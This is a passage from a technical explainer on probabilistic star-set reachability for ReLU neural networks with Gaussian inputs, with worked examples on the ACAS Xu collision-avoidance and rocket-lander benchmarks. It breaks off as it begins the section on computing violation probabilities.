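# Probabilistic star set reachability for neural networks with Gaussian inputs

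## Neural network verification, Gaussian inputs and star sets

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that proves or refutes statements about a trained network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. Unlike testing, it covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tried. The usual task is to determine whether every input in a bounded set leads to an output that meets a given condition. In probabilistic verification, the inputs follow a probability distribution, and the task is to determine how likely a violation is. Probabilistic star sets, or ProbStars, are one way to compute that likelihood when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the network uses ReLU, a common activation function.

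Write f for the network, x for its random input and U for the unsafe region of outputs, which a list of linear inequalities Hy ≤ w describes. The quantity sought is the violation probability

P( f(x) ∈ U ), with x ~ N(μ, Σ),

where N(μ, Σ) is the Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, pose the same problem from the other side and ask for the probability that the output is safe.

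### Verdicts, counts and probabilities

Yes-or-no verification has had its own annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen participating tools. A tool earns points by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, an input that violates it. The organisers run each counterexample through the network themselves. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, define soundness and completeness for such tools. A tool is sound if all its proofs and counterexamples are genuine, and complete if it produces one or the other in finite time for any network.

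A verdict of "violated" doesn't show how much of the input box violates the rule. A network with one violating input gets the same verdict as a network that violates the rule on a tenth of the box. One remedy is to count the violating inputs. For continuous inputs, this means measuring their volume, and the fraction of the box they fill is the violation probability under a uniform distribution. Boetius and colleagues cite a proof that this counting problem, known as #DNN verification, is #P-complete (#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions exist, while NP problems ask whether there is one). The general probabilistic problem is therefore at least as hard in the worst case, though they add that this doesn't settle which instances are solvable in practice.

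*A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) includes a toy network small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first layer computes p = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and q = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the second returns y₁ = p − q and y₂ = p + q.

The output can satisfy both y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≥ 2. For example, the input (1, 1) gives p = 0 and q = 2, so y = (−2, 2). A yes-or-no verifier would report a counterexample and stop. But the only inputs that reach this region lie on the segment x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ 1, at the edge of the box. A segment has no area, so the probability of reaching the region is zero under either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution.

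Without the first inequality, the property is just y₂ ≥ 2. An input satisfies it exactly when x₁ ≥ 1, which holds in a quarter of the box, so its probability under a uniform distribution is 0.25. Goubault and Putot's numerical method bounds this probability between 0.25 and 0.251. Under a Gaussian centred in the box, with the box edges three standard deviations from the centre, the probability is about 0.066. Changing only the input distribution therefore reduces the probability by a factor of almost four.

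### A ReLU network is affine on each of many polytopes

Each layer of a feed-forward network takes a vector x, computes s = Wx + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and then applies an activation function to each entry of s. This notation follows *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026). The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is the activation function max(0, s). A ReLU neuron is active when s is positive, in which case it outputs s, and inactive when s is negative, in which case it outputs zero.

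Suppose somebody fixes in advance which neurons are active. The maximum then disappears from the formula. Each ReLU layer becomes multiplication by a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one, and a network with L layers, the last of them without ReLUs, collapses to a single affine map:

f(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁ x + constant.

Once we fix which earlier neurons are active, each neuron's s is an affine function of x, so requiring that neuron to be active or inactive puts a linear inequality on x. The inputs that produce the chosen pattern are those that satisfy all of these inequalities, and they form a polytope, a region with flat faces. The network is therefore a continuous function that is affine on each of finitely many polytopes, and the polytopes tile the input space.

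In the toy network, the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂ cut the box into four pieces. The output is (−2x₂, 2x₁) where both neurons are active and (0, 0) where both are inactive.

With n neurons there are 2ⁿ patterns, and so at most 2ⁿ pieces. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) gives the same order of growth for the number of sets an exact analysis has to handle in the worst case. For 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰. Real networks on small input boxes have far fewer pieces, because most neurons keep the same state across the whole box and most patterns impose contradictory conditions. Using *Reluplex*, an early solver for ReLU networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) often found that once they had fixed the states of about 10% of the neurons, the bounds on the remaining neurons determined their states.

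The piecewise picture also changes the form of the probability question. If the network equals Aᵢx + aᵢ on the polytope Pᵢ, then

P( f(x) ∈ U ) = Σᵢ P( x ∈ Pᵢ and H(Aᵢx + aᵢ) ≤ w ).

Every term on the right is the Gaussian mass of a polytope in the input space. The difficulty comes from the number of terms and the computation each integral requires.

### The Gaussian and affine maps

The multivariate Gaussian N(μ, Σ) in n dimensions has the density

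(2π)^(−n/2) · det(Σ)^(−1/2) · exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

The mean μ gives the centre of the Gaussian distribution, and the covariance matrix Σ gives its spread in each direction and the correlations between coordinates. Gaussians are convenient here because the affine part of every layer maps one Gaussian to another. If x follows N(μ, Σ), then Wx + b follows N(Wμ + b, WΣWᵀ).

Applying a ReLU to a Gaussian variable does not give another Gaussian. If s is standard Gaussian, max(0, s) is exactly zero with probability one half, and its positive values follow the right half of the Gaussian density. After a few layers, the output distribution has no simple formula. It is therefore easier to analyze the network separately on each polytope where it is affine.

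Some Gaussian masses are easy to compute. For independent coordinates, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional terms, and Li and colleagues write each of them with the error function, erf, which every numerical library includes:

P(a ≤ x ≤ b) = ½ [ erf((b − μ)/(√2 σ)) − erf((a − μ)/(√2 σ)) ].

The regions on which a ReLU network is affine are rarely boxes. Their slanted faces impose constraints that involve several coordinates at once, so the product formula doesn't apply and the probability of each region has to be estimated numerically.

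### Star sets

Following polytopes through a network takes a description that survives both steps of a layer. A star set is the set of all points

x = c + Vα, where Cα ≤ d.

Here c is the centre, the columns of the matrix V are the generators, and the entries of α are the predicate variables. The inequalities Cα ≤ d define a polytope in the space of α, and the map c + Vα carries it into the space of x, where it may be stretched, rotated or flattened. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2019) defines a convex star set as an affine transformation of an arbitrary convex polytope. For a box, c is the midpoint, V is the diagonal matrix of its half-widths, and every predicate variable ranges from −1 to 1. If the predicate variables keep this range but V can be any matrix, the set is a zonotope, a shape that many verification tools use. Unlike a zonotope,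 which is always symmetric about its centre, a star set can be asymmetric.

Two operations matter. The first is the affine map x ↦ Wx + b, which sends the star to

{ (Wc + b) + (WV)α : Cα ≤ d }.

The centre and generators change by plain matrix multiplication and the constraints stay as they were. The second is intersection with a half-space gᵀx ≤ h. Substituting c + Vα for x turns this condition into (gᵀV)α ≤ h − gᵀc, so the result is

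{ c + Vα : Cα ≤ d and (gᵀV)α ≤ h − gᵀc }.

Intersecting a star set with a half-space leaves the centre and generators unchanged and adds one row to the constraint list. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) credits the good performance of star sets to their efficiency at affine maps and half-space intersections. Both operations are needed for a ReLU network, where affine maps apply the weights and half-spaces separate active from inactive neurons.

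An alternative is to describe a polytope directly by inequalities on x. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), whose verification toolbox *NNV* offers both representations, report that affine maps then take a lot of computation, as does repeatedly converting between lists of faces and lists of corners. The direct method ran out of time on most of the collision-avoidance networks they tested, and they left it out of the comparison.

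Boxes need less computation than either, but they are less precise, as the toy network shows. The first affine step sends the input box to a tilted rectangle of area 16. The smallest upright box around this rectangle is [−3, 3] × [−3, 3], with area 36, so more than half of it consists of points that no input produces. The corner (3, 3), for example, would require x₁ = 3, which is outside the input range. The box includes this point because it stores only a range for each coordinate, not how both coordinates depend on the same x₁ and x₂. Continuing with intervals gives final bounds of y₁ in [−3, 3] and y₂ in [0, 6]. These bounds overlap the region y₁ ≤ −2, y₂ ≥ 2 in a rectangle, while the exact output set overlaps it only in a single segment.

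The star for the same computation starts with c = 0, V equal to the identity and α = (x₁, x₂). On the piece where both neurons are active, it gains two constraints, −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0. After the second layer, its points are (−2α₂, 2α₁). Intersecting with the region of interest adds α₂ ≥ 1 and α₁ ≥ 1, and together with the original bounds these leave the segment found earlier. Because α still represents the input, the final constraints directly describe the inputs that lead to the region of interest. Tran, Yang and colleagues make the same point about control systems, where the states of the controlled machine and the network's commands stay linked because they are defined by the same predicate variables.

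The ProbStar puts a Gaussian distribution on these same predicate variables. In *StarV*, the paper on the tool that implements the method, Tran, Choi and colleagues describe the result as "an affine mapping of a truncated multivariate Gaussian distribution".

### Two benchmarks: collision avoidance and a rocket landing

Work on ProbStars and competing methods relies heavily on two sets of networks. The older set comes from ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers had stored the manoeuvre logic in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics hardware, and replaced it with 45 small networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. "Network 2-3" is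 the one for the second advisory and the third time value.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. Its five outputs are scores for the advisories clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The selected advisory is the one with the lowest score.

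| Rule | Situation | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P2 | The intruder is at least about 55,948 feet away and much slower than the own aircraft | "Clear of conflict" never has the highest score, so it is never the worst option |
| P3 | The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" never has the lowest score, so the network never advises it |
| P4 | The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the own aircraft | The same as P3 |

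All three unsafe regions have the form Hy ≤ w. For P2 it is the set where y₁ is at least as large as each of the other four scores, which takes four linear inequalities. (Li and colleagues describe the P2 violation as a minimal first output. The original definition and Goubault and Putot's inequalities both have the maximum.)

P2 is a good example of why violation probabilities are useful. Katz and colleagues tested it on 36 networks and found violations in 35, which they later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Since nearly every network violates P2, knowing whether one does doesn't help anyone choose between them. The violation probabilities that Goubault and Putot list from the exact ProbStar analysis do differ, with about 0.045 for network 3-1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for network 5-3.

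Katz and colleagues proved P3 and P4 for 42 networks and deliberately left out 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9. Tran, Yang and colleagues checked all 45 and found three that fail, which must be the omitted ones. In those three networks, the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation, so telling the pilot to carry on is presumably sensible. The probabilistic comparisons use two of these networks, 1-7 for P3 and 1-9 for P4, and report violation probabilities close to 1. Those figures are useful for checking the arithmetic but are poor evidence that the networks are dangerous.

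ACAS Xu is no longer much of a challenge for tools that only decide whether a property holds. Most of the per-query times in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) range from about a second to about a minute. Computing the exact probabilities for property P2 took 7 to 87 minutes per network in the timings that Goubault and Putot reproduce, though on different hardware.

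The second benchmark is a rocket lander, which Yang and colleagues built as a simulation of a Falcon 9 first stage coming down on a barge. Its networks have nine inputs: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the tilt angle θ, the angular velocity ω and the three previous commands. Five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons lead to three commands, which set the main engine's thrust, its angle φ and the side thrust F_S. Two rules concern tilting:

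- If θ lies between −20° and −6°, ω is negative, and neither the previous engine angle nor the previous side thrust is positive, then the network must choose φ < 0 or F_S < 0. This stops the rocket from tilting further to the right.
- If θ lies between 6° and 20° and none of ω, the previous engine angle and the previous side thrust is negative, then the network must choose φ > 0 or F_S > 0. This is the mirror image, for tilting to the left.

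The networks end in a tanh function, which is not piecewise affine, so Yang and colleagues remove it. Tanh preserves signs and both rules depend only on signs, so the same pair of inequalities defines the unsafe region before the tanh.

### The usual input law

The rules define boxes of inputs, with a lower bound lb and an upper bound ub for each coordinate, but no probability distribution over them. The comparisons on both benchmarks therefore use a convention, described by Goubault and Putot, in which the coordinates are independent Gaussians. Each has its mean m = (lb + ub)/2 at the centre of the box and standard deviation σ = (ub − m)/3, so the edge of the box is three standard deviations from the mean.

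A single coordinate then stays inside its bounds with probability 0.9973. For five coordinates the probability is 0.9973⁵ ≈ 0.987, and for nine it is about 0.976. This input probability is an upper limit on any violation probability that counts only inputs inside the box. For example, property P4 fixes the intruder's relative heading at zero, which leaves four random inputs with a joint mass of 0.98924. For network 1-9, the exact ProbStar analysis gives a P4 violation probability of 0.989244, so every input in the box violates P4, up to numerical error. Goubault and Putot's own method gives 1 for the same case.

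The convention is easy to reproduce, but it is not based on measurements from flights or landings. In P2 the bearing and the relative heading both range over the full circle, so centring them at zero makes the most likely encounter an intruder straight ahead, flying in the same direction. Assuming independence is also doubtful for sensor readings from a single encounter. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues warn that reducing such uncertainty to one precise model can create a false sense of confidence, and they instead compute bounds that hold for a family of input distributions.

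## Probabilistic stars and their exact passage through a ReLU network

A probabilistic star, or ProbStar, is a star set with a Gaussian distribution on its predicate variables. Hoang-Dung Tran and co-workers introduced the idea in 2023. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, lists its four parts: the centre c, the generator matrix V, the inequalities Cα ≤ d and a multivariate normal distribution for α. The points of the set are still x = c + Vα, and the probability of the set is

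P( Cα ≤ d ), with α ~ N(μ, Σ).

In this formula μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of α, which may differ from those of x. The set's probability depends only on the constraints and the Gaussian, so c and V, which determine where the points lie, do not appear.

A random input has more than one representation as a ProbStar. The simplest is to let α be the input itself, with c = 0 and V equal to the identity, so that the constraints are the bounds of the box. Another is to standardise each coordinate, so that c holds the midpoints of the box, V is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, and α is standard normal. Under the usual convention, every entry of α then runs from −3 to 3. Both versions describe the same points and have the same probability.

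The word "truncated" in the *StarV* paper's description of ProbStars could mislead. A truncated distribution is normally rescaled so that the mass inside the bounds is 1, but the formula above doesn't rescale anything. For one collision-avoidance query in *StarV*, Tran and colleagues report an input set probability of 0.986574, which is the Gaussian mass of the box without rescaling. The other 1.3% belongs to inputs outside the box, which the analysis doesn't cover.

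### Affine maps leave the probability alone

Each layer starts with an affine map, which changes a star's centre and generators but not its constraints. In a ProbStar, the map also leaves the mean μ and covariance Σ of α unchanged. The probability that α satisfies the constraints therefore stays the same, and its integral doesn't need to be recomputed.

A ProbStar defines its Gaussian over α rather than over x itself, so for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, the Gaussian stays five-dimensional however wide or deep the network is. Tracking the distribution of x directly would become awkward at the first layer, which maps the five inputs to 50 neurons. The 50 values have a 50 × 50 covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, but its rank is at most five because all the randomness comes from the five inputs. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the distribution has no density in 50 dimensions.

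Intersecting a probabilistic star with a half-space adds a constraint that can shrink the polytope but does not change the Gaussian, so the star's probability cannot increase.

### The ReLU step, one neuron at a time

The second half of the layer applies the ReLUs. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, gives an algorithm for doing this with ordinary stars. ProbStars use the same algorithm and copy the Gaussian along. The algorithm processes the layer's neurons one at a time. For neuron i, let cᵢ be the i-th entry of the centre and Vᵢ the i-th row of V, so the value entering the ReLU is cᵢ + Vᵢα. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values of this expression on the set.

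- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active on the whole set, and the set stays as it is.
- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive on the whole set, and cᵢ and Vᵢ become zero.
- If l < 0 < u, the set splits into two ProbStars. The active one gains the constraint −Vᵢα ≤ cᵢ and is otherwise unchanged. The inactive one gains Vᵢα ≤ −cᵢ, and its cᵢ and Vᵢ become zero.

(VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability*, the documentation for the *NNV* toolbox, says that the inactive case sets a generator column to zero. In the notation used here it has to be a row. Each column belongs to one predicate variable, and deleting it would remove that variable's effect on every neuron in the layer.)

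Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues illustrate the step with the square −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. Applying the ReLU to x₁ leaves the right half of the square unchanged and flattens the left half onto the segment x₁ = 0, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. If the inputs in the square follow a Gaussian centred at the origin, the segment gets half of the probability despite having no area, because every input from the left half ends up on it. A ProbStar needs no special treatment for this case, because the flattening changes V, while the probability depends on the half-square of α values, which is as large as before.

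Each ProbStar from a layer's last neuron enters the next layer separately. Processing one branch requires no information from the others, so a computer can process them in parallel. After the final layer, each branch consists of an affine formula for the network's output and a polytope of α values on which that formula is exact.

The safety check then adds the constraints of the unsafe region, Hy ≤ w, to each branch. If the new constraints contradict the old ones, the branch is safe. Otherwise, combining the α values that satisfy all the constraints with the original centre and generators gives the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs. Tran and colleagues call the union of these input sets the complete counter input set. When α has a Gaussian distribution, each set in the union also has a probability.

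### Why the branch probabilities add up

Suppose the input ProbStar has probability p. Then at every later point in the network, the probabilities of all the branches sum to p.

The proof goes step by step through the network. At the start there is a single branch, with probability p. Affine maps don't change any probability. Neither does a ReLU step on a neuron with a fixed sign, since it changes only c and V. That leaves the split, where one branch with constraints Cα ≤ d becomes two. Every α in the old branch has either cᵢ + Vᵢα ≥ 0 or cᵢ + Vᵢα < 0, and never both, so

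P( Cα ≤ d ) = P( Cα ≤ d and cᵢ + Vᵢα ≥ 0 ) + P( Cα ≤ d and cᵢ + Vᵢα < 0 ).

The total is therefore the same after the split as before it, and this holds for every split in every layer.

Linear programming software works with ≤ rather than <, so in practice both halves of a split include the boundary cᵢ + Vᵢα = 0. A split happens only if the neuron's value varies over the set, so Vᵢ isn't zero and the boundary is a hyperplane. If the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, the Gaussian gives any hyperplane probability zero, so counting the boundary twice doesn't change the total probability. If Σ isn't invertible, all the probability mass lies on a lower-dimensional subspace that could coincide with the boundary. Rewriting the input with fewer predicate variables before starting avoids this problem.

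The same argument shows that the branches are disjoint sets of inputs, up to boundaries of probability zero. The violation probability is therefore the sum over polytopes from the previous section, with one term for each branch. The branches often overlap in the output space, because different inputs can give the same output, but the sum needs no correction for this because the input sets are disjoint.

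Additivity also gives a simple test of an implementation. For rule P3 on ACAS Xu network 1-7, the exact run that Tran and colleagues report for *StarV* produces 500 branches, all of which reach the unsafe region. Their probabilities should therefore add up to the input probability, and both figures are 0.986574. The 471 branches for rule P4 on network 1-9 pass the same test. An older run of the P3 query, whose figures Goubault and Putot reproduce, gives 0.976871, about 0.01 less. If the inputs were the same, the proof above rules out the splitting as the cause, so the numerical integration is the likely cause.

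### A worked example with two inputs

The toy network from the previous section is small enough to follow through every step. Its inputs are now called a and b, its hidden neurons are p = max(0, a − b) and q = max(0, a + b), and it now has only one output, y = p + q. An output of at least 2 is unsafe. The inputs are independent and have mean 0. The input a lies in [−2, 2] with standard deviation 2/3, and b lies in [−1, 1] with standard deviation 1/3.

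The example input has α = (a, b), c = (0, 0), V equal to the identity, μ = 0 and Σ diagonal with entries 4/9 and 1/9. Each coordinate is within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.99730, so the input probability is 0.99730² = 0.99461.

The first affine map changes the rows of V to (1, −1) and (1, 1) and leaves the constraints −2 ≤ a ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ b ≤ 1 unchanged.

At neuron p, a − b ranges from −3 to 3, so the set splits. One ProbStar gains the constraint −a + b ≤ 0 and keeps its first row. The other gains a − b ≤ 0, and its first row becomes (0, 0). By symmetry, each has probability 0.49730, half the input probability.

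**Neuron q.** On the ProbStar where p is active, a + b ranges from −2 to 3. The minimum is no longer −3 because a ≥ b and b ≥ −1 imply a ≥ −1. On the ProbStar where p is inactive, a + b ranges from −3 to 2. Zero lies strictly inside both ranges, so both sets split again, giving four branches.

In the output layer, adding the two rows of each branch gives a formula for y. When both neurons are active, the sum is (1, −1) + (1, 1) = (2, 0), so y = 2a.

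| Active neurons | Inputs, within the box | Output y | Range of y | Mass before truncation | Mass within the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p and q | a ≥ \|b\| | 2a | 0 to 4 | 0.3524 | 0.3509 |
| neither | a ≤ −\|b\| | 0 | 0 | 0.3524 | 0.3509 |
| p only | b ≤ −\|a\| | a − b | 0 to 2 | 0.1476 | 0.1464 |
| q only | b ≥ \|a\| | a + b | 0 to 2 | 0.1476 | 0.1464 |
| Sum | | | | 1 | 0.9946 |

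The masses before truncation can be computed from the wedges' angles after rescaling. Dividing each input by its standard deviation gives s = a/(2/3) and t = b/(1/3). The pair (s, t) is standard normal and its distribution is the same in every direction, so the probability of a wedge with its tip at the origin is its angle divided by 360°. The condition a ≥ |b| becomes |t| ≤ 2s. This wedge extends arctan 2 = 63.43° to either side of the s-axis, or 126.87° in total, so its probability is 126.87/360 = 0.3524. The "p only" and "q only" wedges each span 53.13° and have probability 0.1476. In the original coordinates all four wedges have right angles at the origin, but the two centred on the a-axis have more probability because a's standard deviation is twice b's.

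Cutting the wedges off at the edges of the box lowers the probability of each large wedge by about 0.0015 and of each small one by about 0.0012. The remaining probabilities add up to the input probability, as they must according to the proof.

Now for the unsafe region. As a constraint of the form Hy ≤ w, it is −y ≤ −2.

- With both neurons active, −2a ≤ −2 means a ≥ 1. The earlier constraint a ≥ |b| is now redundant, since |b| never exceeds 1. The violating inputs are the rectangle 1 ≤ a ≤ 2, −1 ≤ b ≤ 1.
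- With neither active, y = 0 and the constraint is impossible.
- With only p active, y = a − b equals 2 at the single corner (1, −1) and is smaller everywhere else. With only q active the same happens at (1, 1). These points have probability zero, though a solver that only looks for feasible points would still flag both branches as touching the unsafe region.

The violation probability comes entirely from the branch with both neurons active. Write Φ for the standard normal distribution function. The lower edge a = 1 is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the upper edge a = 2 is three, so

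P(violation) = [Φ(3) − Φ(1.5)] × 0.99730 = 0.06546 × 0.99730 = 0.0653.

The three output ranges in the example overlap, but this doesn't matter because the inputs that produce them don't overlap. For instance, an output of y = 1 can come from a = 0.5 with both neurons active, or from either branch with one active neuron.

Two other figures for the same event are easy to confuse with 0.0653. Without the box, the probability of a ≥ 1 is 1 − Φ(1.5) = 0.0668, within the bounds of 0.066 and 0.067 that Goubault and Putot compute with their own method. Dividing 0.0653 by the input probability gives 0.0656, the chance of a violation given that the input is in the box. The gaps are small here because the box leaves out only 0.5% of the mass. For an event with a probability of one in a million, they could be far larger than the answer.

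### What linear programs do, and how many branches there are

In the example, one can read off each neuron's range by eye. In general, finding l and u means minimising and maximising cᵢ + Vᵢα subject to Cα ≤ d. These are linear programs, problems with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard solvers handle quickly. Linear programs can also detect branches whose constraints contradict each other. Tran and colleagues compute all the ranges when a set enters the layer, before any of that layer's splits. After a few splits those ranges can be too wide, so a later split may produce an empty branch. An empty branch contributes zero to every sum, so it wastes time but doesn't change the results. VeriVITAL recommends pruning such branches early.

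The set of branches depends on the network and the box, but not on the Gaussian's μ or Σ. An analysis of a different distribution on the same box can therefore reuse the branches and recompute only the integrals. Under a uniform distribution, for instance, the four regions of the worked example have probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. An exact analysis also needs integrals only for the branches that reach the unsafe region. The filtered analysis drops unlikely branches along the way, so it must estimate probabilities in the hidden layers too.

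Each linear program is fast, but there can be a great many of them. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, consider an image with 224 × 224 pixels and 32 channels, which has 1.6 million values. At a hundredth of a second per program, computing two bounds for each value would take about nine hours (they say about ten). So they first compute a rough range for each value from the ranges of the predicate variables alone, using only additions and multiplications. If the rough range lies on one side of zero, so does the true range, and no linear program is needed. In the worked example, the rough range for q stays at −3 to 3 after the first split, while the linear program narrows it to −2 to 3. Both ranges include negative and positive values, so the set splits either way.

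Tran and colleagues show that in the worst case, when all 2ⁿ activation patterns of n neurons produce a branch, checking a rule amounts to solving 2ⁿ feasibility problems. Each problem has up to n constraints from the splits, plus those of the input set and the rule, and has as many variables as the input set has predicate variables. For ProbStars, this means computing up to 2ⁿ Gaussian integrals over polytopes in the low-dimensional space of those variables.

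The bound on the number of branches is much lower for a network with few inputs, because k hyperplanes divide an m-dimensional space into at most C(k,0) + C(k,1) + ⋯ + C(k,m) regions, where C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j of them. Fifty neurons and five inputs give at most 2,369,936 regions, compared with 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ sign patterns. The same bound applies to each branch in every layer, because every branch still has only five predicate variables. Six layers of 50 neurons can therefore produce at most about 2 × 10³⁸ branches, rather than 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰. Both numbers are too large to enumerate, but the first accounts for the low input dimension.

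Actual counts are far lower still. For rule P2 on network 1-6, Tran and colleagues report 376,352 branches, about as many as 18 or 19 neurons would produce if each split every set. Of these, 80,621 reach the unsafe region, with a combined probability of only 9 × 10⁻⁶. The exact run took 21 minutes on 16 cores. The P3 and P4 queries, with about 500 branches each, took under eight seconds.

The difference comes mostly from the input box, which is much larger for P2 than for P3 and P4, so far more neurons change sign on it. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* shows the same pattern for ordinary stars in a separate implementation. Its exact analysis averages about 12 hours per network for P2, with three networks timing out at 48 hours, compared with less than five minutes for P3 and less than two for P4.

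*SyReNN* (2021), a paper on another tool for analysing networks, cites Hanin and Rolnick's result that the expected number of linear pieces in a randomly initialised ReLU network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Training changes the weights, so the result doesn't guarantee the same for a trained network, but it suggests that exponential growth isn't typical.

### Which activation functions allow exact propagation

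The argument so far relies only on the ReLU being affine on each of finitely many intervals, so it also applies to any other activation function with this property. For the probabilistic analysis, Tran and colleagues name ReLU, LeakyReLU, Satlin and Satlins, a symmetric version of Satlin.

LeakyReLU returns s when s is positive and γs when it is negative, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. A neuron whose range includes zero still gives two branches. The only difference from ReLU is that the negative branch multiplies cᵢ and Vᵢ by γ instead of setting them to zero.

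Satlin returns 0 below 0, s between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1, so it can split a set into three. The middle branch gains two constraints and keeps its row, while each outer branch gains one constraint and a constant value, with Vᵢ = 0 and cᵢ equal to 0 or 1. The three pieces are disjoint and cover the original set, so the branch probabilities still add up, but the worst-case number of sets rises from 2ⁿ to 3ⁿ. Satlins works the same way with limits at −1 and 1. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* generalizes this step to adjustable limits. It also gives exact steps for the hard sigmoid and for the unit step function, which jumps from one constant to another, so the activation function doesn't have to be continuous.

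Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch in image networks, splits sets in a similar way. Tran and colleagues give an example in which the maximum is taken over 4 + α and 3, with α between −2 and 2. The first value is larger when α > −1, so the set splits at α = −1. If α were Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2/3, the parts above and below the split would have probabilities 0.932 and 0.065. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) lists convolutional and pooling layers among those for which exact analysis can be practical.

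Sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere, so no finite number of affine pieces reproduces them. Suppose two hidden neurons return tanh(a) and tanh(b), and a ReLU in the next layer receives tanh(a) + tanh(b) − 1. The boundary between the ReLU's active and inactive regions is then a curve in the (a, b) plane, so linear inequalities Cα ≤ d cannot describe both regions. A tanh at the end of a network, as in the rocket lander, often causes no difficulty, because a limit on a single output, tanh(s) ≤ t with t between −1 and 1, is equivalent to the linear constraint s ≤ artanh(t).

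Ordinary star sets have a way around curved functions, and around ReLU splits too, but it fits badly with probabilities. Rather than split, the tool adds a new predicate variable β for the neuron's output and bounds it by straight lines. For a ReLU whose input xᵢ ranges from l to u, the constraints are

β ≥ 0, β ≥ xᵢ and β ≤ u(xᵢ − l)/(u − l),

and they form a triangle that contains the true graph. The result is a single set with one extra variable. But β has no distribution. For a given input, the true output is one definite number, while the triangle allows a whole interval and gives no information about which values in it are likely. Treating β as another Gaussian would be making up data. One could in principle eliminate the extra variables and take the Gaussian mass of the remaining polytope as an upper bound on the violation probability, but eliminating variables from a large system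 of inequalities is itself expensive. *StarV* accepts sigmoid and tanh networks for yes-or-no verification and keeps its probabilistic analysis to piecewise linear functions.

### Correlated inputs

The algorithm does not require independent inputs. The definition allows any covariance matrix Σ, and the proof of additivity does not use its entries. The branches are the same when the inputs are correlated, but their probabilities change.

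Suppose a and b in the worked example have correlation 0.5. Then Σ has entries 4/9 and 1/9 on the diagonal and 1/9 off it. By a classical formula, two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation r are both positive with probability ¼ + arcsin(r)/(2π). For a − b and a + b, r rises from 0.6 to 0.655, so the mass of the branch with both neurons active, before truncation, rises from 0.3524 to 0.3636. The mass of each branch with a single active neuron falls to 0.1364. The violation probability within the box drops only slightly, from 0.0653 to 0.0648, because the violation depends on a alone, apart from the limits on b.

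Moving the correlation out of the distribution and into the set can simplify the calculation. The covariance is factored as Σ = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and α is written as μ + Lz, where z is standard normal. The constraints become CLz ≤ d − Cμ, the generators become VL and the centre becomes c + Vμ. The result is an equivalent ProbStar with independent predicate variables, and Tran states the integral in this form. In the example, a = 0.667z₁ and b = 0.167z₁ + 0.289z₂. The limits on b involve both variables, so the box becomes a slanted parallelogram. One-dimensional probabilities therefore can't be multiplied together, and even the input probability needs numerical integration.

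The factorisation also works when the input has fewer sources of randomness than coordinates. For example, if two independent disturbances drive all five inputs of a controller, V is a 5 × 2 matrix, α has two entries, and every integral is two-dimensional.

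## Computing the violation probability and how exact it is

In the exact analysis, the violating part of a branch with constraints Cᵢα ≤ dᵢ and output y = cᵢ + Vᵢα is the polytope

Qᵢ = { α : Cᵢα ≤ dᵢ and HVᵢα ≤ w − Hcᵢ }.

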